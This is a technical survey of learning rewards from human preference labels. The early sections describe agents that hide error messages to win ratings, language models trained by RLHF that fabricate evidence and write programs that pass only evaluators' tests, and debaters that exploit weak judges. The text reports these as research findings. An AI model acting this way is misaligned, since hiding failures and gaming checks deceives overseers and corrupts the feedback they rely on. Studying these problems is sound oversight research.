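If the rater compares one run from each agent, picks the better log, and tosses a coin when both are clean, the hiding agent wins 70% of the labels. The honest agent shows an error in 40% of its runs and loses those comparisons, then wins half of the rest. A rater who knew the outcomes would choose the honest agent 55% of the time. Collecting ten thousand labels instead of a hundred gives a more precise estimate of the 70% rate but doesn't change it, and a policy trained on these labels learns to hide its errors.

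A more suspicious rater would make the same mistake as the optimistic one. If she thinks a clean log means success with probability p, she estimates a success rate of 0.6p for the honest agent and p for the hiding agent, so she prefers the hiding agent for any p above zero. If half the runs come from each agent, 69% of clean logs are successes, and a rater who believed exactly that would still prefer the hiding agent. To rank the agents correctly, she would need to know which one wrote the log. A clean log from the honest agent means certain success and one from the hiding agent means a 50% chance of success, which gives the true rates of 60% and 50%.

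### How good a run looks and how good it is

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, build a general model of this situation. A run of the agent is a sequence of states s with a true return G(s), the total reward over the run. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as the log, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which runs could have produced it. She is Boltzmann-rational, except that she compares the returns she expects under her belief. A learner that ignores this and fits the usual model to her labels will infer

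$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s'),$$

which is how good the run looks to her. Training then maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, when it should maximise the average of G, written J. DPO has the same problem, since it fits the same choices.

The return G_obs can be higher or lower than the return G. Lang and colleagues define a run's overestimation error as E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and its underestimation error as E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), and average both over a policy's runs. They then compare the policy with a reference policy, which in their main result is the truly best policy.

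A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference's. For example, an agent installing a graphics package can redirect its error messages where nobody will see them. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return J are both lower than the reference's. For example, an agent can print a long, detailed log to prove that an installation worked, although the user would rather not have the clutter. The researchers compare this agent to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week.

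They prove that if training on J_obs produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't optimal under J_obs, then the trained policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its left side is larger. Its right side must be larger too, which means that the trained policy has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation and that training has unlimited labels.

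Neither definition requires intent, and an agent can meet the definition of overjustification without doing anything to justify its behavior. In the example with the two agents, the hiding agent's average overestimation error is 0.45 and the honest agent's is zero, so the hiding agent shows deceptive inflation relative to the honest one. Its underestimation error is also slightly lower, at 0.05 against 0.06, because it has fewer successes for the rater to underrate. It therefore meets the definition of overjustification as well.

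### When the labels fit several rewards

With a model of what the rater believes after seeing each log, the learner could try to infer the true return from the rater's labels. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes fails even with unlimited labels and a perfect model of the rater.

The two agents show why. If a visible error has a return of 0, a success *a*, and a hidden failure *b*, then a clean log affects the rater's choices only through the sum 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*. If the labels put this sum at 0.9, the true values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 fit, but *a* = 0 and *b* = 9 fit equally well. A policy trained on the second pair would fail every time and hide it.

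In general, two returns produce the same labels if they differ by a constant plus some G′ with

$$G' \in \ker B \,\cap\, \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

The set ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each belief the rater might form, and im Γ contains every return that a reward on individual states can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. In their version of the hidden-error example, the ambiguity is large enough to allow a policy with very high regret relative to the truly best policy. In their verbose-log example, the ambiguity contains only zero, so the labels determine the return.

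They then tested whether modelling the rater's view helps in practice. They simulated a rater in the two installation tasks, fitted a reward to her exact choice probabilities, with and without a model of her beliefs, and computed the best policy for each:

| Task | Chance an attempt succeeds | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary learner | Learner that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
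| CUDA | 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Installs with ordinary log | Skips installation (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Skips installation | Installs with ordinary log (optimal) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Installs with verbose log | Installs with ordinary log (optimal) |

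Modelling the rater's belief produced the best policy in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute one of these, the second row, to luck, because under their theory the labels leave the return ambiguous there. The method therefore worked for the intended reason in two cases, both on the task without ambiguity. The experiments also gave it the rater's exact beliefs and noiseless choice frequencies, which no developer has.

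### Describing beliefs by features

Nobody looks at a log and forms a probability distribution over every possible sequence of computer states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace this with something more plausible. The rater thinks in features, such as "the package works", and attaches a reward R to each. A run has true feature strengths λ(s), and an observation gives the rater believed feature strengths ε(o). The true return and the rater's verdict are then

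$$G(s) = \langle \lambda(s), R \rangle, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle.$$

In 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only hovered between the ball and the camera, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A learner that accounted for the evaluators' mistake could credit their approval to grasping, which is what they liked, instead of to hovering.

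This works even if the rater's beliefs are false, as long as they vary enough. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return. This holds whenever the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features the rater expects under different observations. The two-agent example fails this test if the rater sees only clean logs. Suppose she also judges some runs from a progress report, which she thinks is equally likely to mean a success or a hidden failure. The labels then determine both 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.5a + 0.5b, which is enough to solve for a and b.

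How well this works with real data depends on how different the two beliefs are. If the rater read the progress report as an 85% chance of success and a 15% chance of hidden failure, the solution for a hidden failure would be

$$b = 18 \times (\text{value of report}) - 17 \times (\text{value of clean log}),$$

so a small mistake in either value becomes a big one in b. Lang and colleagues had proved in 2024 that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred return when no ambiguity remains. But the constant in that bound grows without limit as the beliefs get closer to being ambiguous.

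Developers can't list the features a person thinks in, so Lang and Forré don't require an exact model of that person's beliefs. A belief model can replace the true one if it is complete and covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of return and feedback the true one allows. They suggest taking the features from a large pretrained AI model, since interpretability research has found that many human concepts correspond to linear directions in such models.

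The two requirements conflict, however, because a large set of features is more likely to cover whatever the rater has in mind, but each extra feature is another unknown to determine from the feedback. The learner also needs to know what the rater believes about an output, which may be quite different from what the AI model represents as true. The paper is entirely theoretical, and its main results assume that raters can assign an exact number to everything they see.

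### Mistaken beliefs about what happens next

A rater may see everything in a clip and still be wrong about where it leads. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that a learner can sometimes recover the reward anyway. They assume that the rater scores a clip by its bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where r is the reward for each step and V is whatever the rater expects to follow from the final state. V may be wrong.

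In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. A rater who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that treats her belief as correct would assign reward to the left edge. A learner that fits the reward r and her forecast V separately can attribute her preference to a mistaken forecast and keep the reward on the treasure. The two can be separated because clips that end in the same state have the same V, so a choice between them depends only on r.

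The proof assumes that the rater's preferences over complete futures follow from some reward function. It also assumes that she compares clips as if the rest of each run followed one fixed model of the agent and its environment, in which the starting point doesn't affect how the agent spends its time in the long run. A rater who thinks that a crash ends a robot's work for good, while safe driving continues forever, violates this last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover beliefs about irreversible accidents of this kind. The theorem also doesn't help with the clean log, because V corrects mistakes about the future, and a rater who can't see a hidden failure is mistaken about what has already happened.

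Beliefs about the future also depend on how capable the rater thinks the agent is. A short road along a cliff suits a perfect driver and a longer inland road suits a clumsy one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that labellers should judge actions by what the agent will be able to do after training, not by what an ideal agent could do. In a simplified setting with noiseless labels, they bound the loss from misjudging the value of one action by δ:

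$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Regret here is measured against the best policy that any labelling of the same clips could produce. The discount factor, γ, is the weight on each later step. At γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 100 times δ. The paper extends the bound to several misjudged actions by using the largest δ, but a labeller who overrates one action and underrates another in the same state could cause up to twice the loss this bound allows.

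One test of the advice used a grid world with cliffs, where the agent took random steps at a fixed rate and simulated labellers assumed various rates. The correct assumption gave the highest return at three of the four noise levels. At a noise level of 10%, though, assuming a perfect agent gave a return of 3.1, against 1.5 for the correct assumption. At 30%, the correct assumption gave a return only 0.4 higher than assuming a perfect agent.

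Evidence that people's labels depend on their beliefs about an agent's abilities comes from a driving simulator study. One group of participants first watched a car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Each person then compared 15 pairs of clips, choosing between faster and more cautious driving in each pair. The group that saw the crash preferred the cautious clips more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). Neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with the highest confidence. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds.

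### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training should produce convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and now well out of date. They trained one to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argue for its answers, using a reward model fitted either to general chat preferences or to people's judgements of such arguments. They trained the other to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

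People then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators who judged answers to the questions could read the story and had three minutes per answer. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
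| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing. A second round of training on such judgements would start with less reliable labels than the first.

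The trained model made up more believable evidence and defended one answer throughout, while the original model sometimes started by defending A and ended by defending B. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been nearly perfect at detecting flaws that researchers had planted in another model, but it was little better than chance at detecting the trained model's flaws.

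The experiment now looks like doubtful evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead, though many people took it as proof. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a post for the 2026 ICLR blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut each story to about a tenth of its length during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could only make the arguments more persuasive. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

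Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model with room for the whole story and also giving the story to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support this. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Some of the difference must therefore come from the newer model or from having it reason step by step. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

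A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. The reply is a reasonable defence of a narrower claim. A reward model without the story is a very clear case of a rater who can't check the output, and people did approve more wrong answers after the policy was trained against it. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens when the reward model and the policy can both see the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback.

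### How much help would be enough

A developer can try to give raters the missing information, either with more evidence or with another AI system that points out faults. The two installation agents give a sense of how good this help has to be. Suppose an assistant exposes a share c of the hidden failures and never raises a false alarm. The hiding agent's log then looks clean in 1 − 0.5c of its runs, against 60% for the honest agent. The labels favour the honest agent only when

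$$1 - 0.5c < 0.6, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > 0.8.$$

An assistant that catches three quarters of the hidden failures sounds useful, but the labels would still reward hiding them.

The developer could instead pay for a full check of a random sample of runs and train the reward model only on those labels. The honest agent wins 55% of fully checked comparisons, so about 400 of them would put its lead two standard errors above zero, which no number of unchecked labels can do. If the developer mixes in unchecked labels, the honest agent keeps its lead only when checked labels make up more than 80% of the total.

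### Evidence, arguments and human raters

Trials with people suggest that evidence helps raters more than argument does. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually accurate, with various kinds of AI assistance. On 280 examples, showing them search results and selected evidence raised average accuracy to 73.3%, a significant improvement over no assistance (p = 0.023). Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, and accuracy was significantly lower with a debate between AI systems than with the evidence alone (p = 0.003). One possible reason is that people follow the AI's opinion even when it is wrong.

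How well a form of help appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. Researchers often use consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. In many studies they assign the answer so that the AI defends a false one half the time, which makes debate look good by comparison. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it considers correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two human studies in which none of the tested forms of help beat open consultancy overall. Its researchers knew of no published test in which any had done so with human judges and a current frontier model. Open consultancy is hard to beat because a strong model is usually right, and a person who simply agrees with it will be right just as often without providing any check on it.

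The largest recent human trial is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a consultant assigned to one side replaced the debate, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

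Debate raised accuracy to 57.6%, above the 50% at which more labels start to help, but 42% of the labels were still wrong. Even if those errors were random, the developer would need about 43 times as many labels as with perfect raters to reach the same certainty about a close pair. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. If so, the final result isn't clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct.

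Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions it hadn't covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. However, the p-value was 1.0, so this rise is not evidence that the benefit carried over. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting gave a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance (p = 0.068).

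### Critiques for AI raters

Whether criticism helps an AI rater seems to depend on the critic and on what the rater does with the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy using macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight so that a judge can't score well by approving everything.

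| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) |

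In the three pairings that improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated the criticism as testimony to summarise, checking less often than it did without a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, as the researchers say, and the gain for the first pairing halved to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

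Debate mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. In the pairings that improved, false approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections hardly changed. False approvals are the more harmful error in a reward signal because they train the policy to repeat mistakes, while false rejections only fail to reward correct solutions. A reduction of this size would still fall well short of the 80% needed in the example of the two agents.

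A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit with less work, and the back-and-forth added no measurable improvement. Critics can also invent faults, as Elasky and colleagues note from earlier work on summaries and code, so a judge that believes every criticism replaces one systematic error with another. The judge in these tests could see the whole problem and solution, but a critic that sees only the same clean log as the rater has no evidence of a fault to point out.

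Another approach is decomposition, which looks for a smaller question that the rater can answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for the specific claim their disagreement depends on. AI systems work together to reduce a dispute to such a claim, which the judge then checks. The researchers argue that this is easier for a weak judge than weighing two persuasive speeches. For example, a dispute over whether an installation worked might depend on whether the program starts, which the rater can test. But this helps only if some checkable claim settles the dispute, and the judge has to rely on the AI systems to find the right one.

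Most of these trials measure how much assistance helps raters before anyone trains a policy on their judgments. Training then rewards the policy for exploiting whatever the rater still misses. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies of this problem. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

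## What the rating form and the choice of pairs leave out

Even a rater who sees everything and never errs can only answer the question on the form, and most forms show her two outputs and require her to pick one. The learner knows exactly which options she had, but with so few options, her choices leave out information that more labels of the same kind can't supply.

### The better of two bad answers

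Suppose the two answers to one prompt have rewards of −3 and −2, and the two answers to another have rewards of 2 and 3. The margin is 1 in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning. The labels look the same, even though the rater would reject both answers to the first prompt and accept both answers to the second.

This can do harm because the policy is not limited to those two answers. It can also produce a third, such as a refusal, which might have a reward of 0. The labels on the first prompt favour the answer worth −2 and don't show that refusing would be better. This problem occurs in the HH-RLHF pairs where both answers help with a harmful request.

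One remedy is a "both bad" button. In terms of the Boltzmann formula, the button is a third option in the choice set, and its reward is the level at which an answer becomes acceptable. If that level is 0 and beta is 1, then

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

| Rewards of the two answers | Rater picks the better one | Picks the worse one | Presses "both bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
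| −3 and −2 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 84.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |

Raters who pick an answer still choose the better one 73% of the time. But the share who press the button now differs greatly between the prompts, and that share determines each reward relative to the acceptable level. Strict raters will set that level higher than lenient ones, so a developer may have to estimate it separately for each rater.

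A forced choice also hides how strongly people feel. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) construct two populations that give identical labels. In the first, everyone values B at 0.69 more than A, so A wins a third of the comparisons. In the second, half the raters value B enormously more than A and the other half prefer A by about 0.69, so A again wins a third. B's average reward can be higher in the second population by any amount, but no method can distinguish the two populations using only choices between A and B.

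### Ties

Some forms let the rater declare a tie. Under a model by Rao and Kupper from 1967, the rater perceives the margin m with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived margin is smaller than a threshold η. This gives

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(m - \eta), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-m - \eta),$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model from 1970 instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. In both models, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes, ties become more likely as the scores get closer. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains how they differ. Davidson's model keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between A winning and B winning, and Rao and Kupper's doesn't.

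The difference between Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's matters to a developer who discards ties. Under Rao and Kupper's model, with a margin of 1 and a threshold of 1, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 12% and the rest are ties. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the wins alone then gives a margin of 1.43, while counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 0.80. If raters follow Davidson's model, discarding ties leaves the margin at 1 and only wastes data.

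*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that including ties in the likelihood improves preference modelling, but the researchers had no human-labelled preference data with ties to test this on. A tie button also cannot replace a "both bad" button. Both tie models depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so for the same difference they predict a tie as often between two terrible answers as between two excellent ones.

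### Graded answers

Other forms ask how much better the preferred answer is. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven levels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Developers have mostly used such grades by adjusting the Bradley-Terry loss by hand. Llama 2's developers tried requiring the gap between the two answers' scores to be 3 points larger when one was "significantly better", with smaller increases for weaker preferences. HelpSteer2's developers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. A third method replaces the label with a probability between 65% and 95%.

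Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, derive a loss from a model of how raters grade. The rater perceives the margin with random error, as in Rao and Kupper's model, but now there are several thresholds t₁ < t₂ < t₃, and

$$P(\text{A better by at least level } k) = \sigma(m - t_k).$$

The probability of each level is the difference between two such terms, and perceived margins between −t₁ and t₁ count as ties. Training fits the thresholds together with the reward model and penalises large thresholds, because otherwise thresholds and rewards could grow together without limit.

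With thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a rater is about six times as likely to choose "significantly better" when the margin is 4 as when it is 1, and about five times as likely to choose "slightly better" when the margin is 1 as when it is 4. A plain vote for A is only 1.3 times as likely at the larger margin. One graded label therefore gives much more information about the size of the margin, but none about whether both answers are bad.

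Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two HelpSteer datasets. Averaged over these six runs, the best version of their new loss scored 0.785 on the RewardBench test, compared with 0.738 to 0.768 for the three older, hand-adjusted losses. The advantage is less consistent than they suggest, because across RewardBench and a second test, RM-Bench, the new loss beat the best of the older three in only seven of twelve comparisons.

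In one comparison with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the grades, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average margin by which the model preferred the wrong answer fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in margin may partly reflect a change in scale, because the penalty on thresholds also limits the size of the rewards and the paper doesn't divide by each model's typical margin.

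The researchers also replaced some of the training labels with a level drawn at random. Such a draw points the wrong way only three times in seven, so these noise rates are milder than they look:

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed, on average | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
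| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The paper claims that performance with 25% of labels disturbed matches the clean baseline. This is true on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by almost four points. That drop might be chance, because in another test the score rose by about as much, from 0.808 to 0.846, when the share of disturbed labels increased from 75% to 100%.

The other test moved labels up or down by one level at random. These shifts have no consistent direction and can never turn a preference for A into a preference for B, yet the paper calls them systematic and credits the learned thresholds with absorbing them. Simulating a rater who always leaned towards the first answer would be a harder test, and the best version couldn't represent that bias because it uses the same thresholds in both directions. The researchers also didn't train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the noisy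 data, so the experiment doesn't show that graded labels make a reward model more robust.

### Choosing from a longer list

A developer can show several outputs and have the rater pick the best or rank them all. For a single pick, the likelihood is the Boltzmann formula with every output on the list in the denominator. The usual model of a ranking, called Plackett-Luce, is a series of such picks, in which the rater takes the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on:

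$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}} \cdot \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}}.$$

These formulas assume that adding an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The odds of A against B are exp(r(A) − r(B)) whatever other options are listed, because the denominator cancels. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

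The assumption fails when options resemble each other. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet when half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. With the options "dog" and "cat", each gets 50%. If the developer adds "feline", the formula with equal rewards predicts a third for each option. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split their half of the votes between "cat" and "feline".

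A learner that makes this assumption can infer the wrong preference. Suppose 60% of raters like concise answers and 40% like detailed ones, and every list has two concise answers and one detailed one. Each concise answer gets 30% of the picks and the detailed one gets 40%. The fitted reward is therefore 0.29 higher for detailed answers, even though most raters prefer concise ones. More data makes this wrong result more certain. If each list had one answer of each kind, the fitted reward would correctly be 0.41 higher for concise answers.

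Xu and colleagues work out when this happens if the starting model writes the answers on each list. Let ζ be the share of its answers that are of the popular kind, and n the length of the list. With unlimited data, the unpopular kind gets the higher reward whenever the share of raters in the majority is below

$$\frac{\zeta - \zeta^n}{1 - \zeta^n - (1-\zeta)^n}.$$

With two answers, the share needed to win is always 50%, so the majority wins. With four answers and ζ = 0.8, it is 66%, and with very long lists it approaches 80%. The more often the starting model already writes what most people want, the larger the majority has to be to win.

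Another test of this used a small language model as the reward model and GPT-4 as the simulated rater. The only prompt was whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize, and the rater picked an answer written by GPT-4 over one by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. The reward model correctly predicted about 70% of test choices when trained on pairs, but less than 50% when each training list had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

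The "both bad" formula has the same weakness. If two answers are near copies with a reward of 0, the formula gives a one-third chance that the rater rejects both. She would reject either one half the time if she saw it alone, and adding a near copy should not change that.

### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Showing only two outputs at a time avoids vote splitting, but near-duplicates can still change the reward. When raters disagree, no single set of scores may fit every pair. If raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks outputs by their average win rate, which depends on the opponents. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three groups of raters and three outputs:

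| Output | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average | Average with a copy of c added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47.0% | 47.8% |

An output counts as winning half the time against itself or its copy. Output b does well against c and output a doesn't, so adding a copy of c moves b into first place even though nobody's preferences have changed. If all raters shared one reward and followed the Bradley-Terry model, the model's scores would fit every pair and the copy wouldn't change the ranking.

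Their remedy is to weight each output by the share of all possible outputs that are closer to it than to any other output in the data. An output and its near copy then share roughly the weight the original had alone. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights. The researchers prove that adding a copy changes this method's rewards by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original.

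Both methods were tested on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate descriptions moved the ordinary method's highest average reward from romance to art but barely changed the weighted method's rewards. The test used one prompt and deliberately unbalanced data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

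Some methods that train the policy directly can favour the less popular answer even when each rater sees only two outputs. Xu and colleagues analyse one, inclusive learning, that uses the log-probability of an answer under the policy as its reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer, which has 10 equivalent wordings, and 40% prefer a long one, which has 100. To match the labels, the policy makes each short wording 1.5 times as likely as each long one. The long answer still appears 87% of the time, because it has ten times as many wordings. DPO doesn't have this problem with pairs, because it uses each answer's probability relative to the starting model.

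### Similarity in the choice formula

The same correction can go into the model of how people choose. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, studied robot paths, where a rater who demonstrates a route has countless near-identical alternatives. Their formula divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options:

$$P(c) \propto \frac{\exp(r(c))}{\sum_{c'} s(c, c')},$$

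where s measures how similar two options are. Suppose one route passes an obstacle on the left and three near-identical routes pass it on the right, all equally good. The Boltzmann formula gives the left route 25%, and the corrected one gives it close to 50%.

People's choices were closer to the corrected formula's prediction than to the Boltzmann formula's. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. When another 37 people had one route on the left and three on the right, 41% went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann formula predicted 23% and the corrected formula predicted 47.5%. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the result.

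The evidence is mixed on which formula is better for inferring rewards. In simulations, each formula worked better when the simulated rater followed it. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people demonstrate tasks on a robot arm, and inferred rewards using several random samples of alternative paths. With one demonstration at a time, the corrected formula gave more consistent results on two of the three tasks, mainly when the samples were small. The Boltzmann formula was more consistent when they pooled everyone's demonstrations. Nobody knew the true rewards, so it is unclear which formula was more accurate.

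Both corrections depend on a measure of similarity that matches what raters care about. Procaccia and colleagues assume that rewards change gradually with the distance between texts, which might be measured by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). Two programs that differ by one character may have almost identical embeddings even though one runs and the other crashes. Treating them as duplicates would give less weight to a comparison that raters have good reason to care about.

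### When the options depend on the rater

So far, the options shown haven't depended on who was choosing. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) studies what happens when the options do depend on the chooser. In its example, a quarter of people are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Nobody wants a fish. Overall, people would choose a dog 62.5% of the time, with or without a fish among the options.

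Now suppose cat people see the list without a fish three quarters of the time, and dog people see it only a quarter of the time. Without a fish, 50% of the choices come from dog people and 50% are for a dog. With a fish, 90% come from dog people and 70% are for a dog. It looks as if a fish makes dogs more attractive, and more data from the same source would only strengthen that impression.

Tomlinson and colleagues argue that this has misled researchers who use two well-known surveys of travel in San Francisco. In both, a model in which the available options influence preferences fits significantly better than one without that effect. Once both models account for travellers' characteristics, the improvement is no longer significant (p = 0.08 for trips to work and 0.36 for shopping). The people who compiled the surveys had worked out each traveller's options from those characteristics. Driving,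 for instance, was an option only for people with a licence and a car in the household.

One correction weights each choice by the inverse of the probability that the person would see that list. In the pet example, choices from the list without a fish get a weight of 4/3 for cat people and 4 for dog people. This restores the population's proportions and gives the correct 62.5%. The method requires data on whatever determined who saw which list, and everyone must have had some chance of seeing every list. The San Francisco surveys don't meet the second condition, because people without a car never had driving as an option.

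The other correction is to include people's characteristics in the reward itself. This works without weights, but only if those characteristics capture all the relevant differences in preference, a condition that is usually harder to meet.

In hotel bookings from Expedia, weighting greatly reduced customers' apparent dislike of high prices. A plausible reason is that the site had already selected hotels that suited each customer, who then chose the cheapest. The researchers had no bookings from randomly chosen lists of hotels, so they couldn't check whether the weighted estimates predict choices from such lists better than the unweighted ones.

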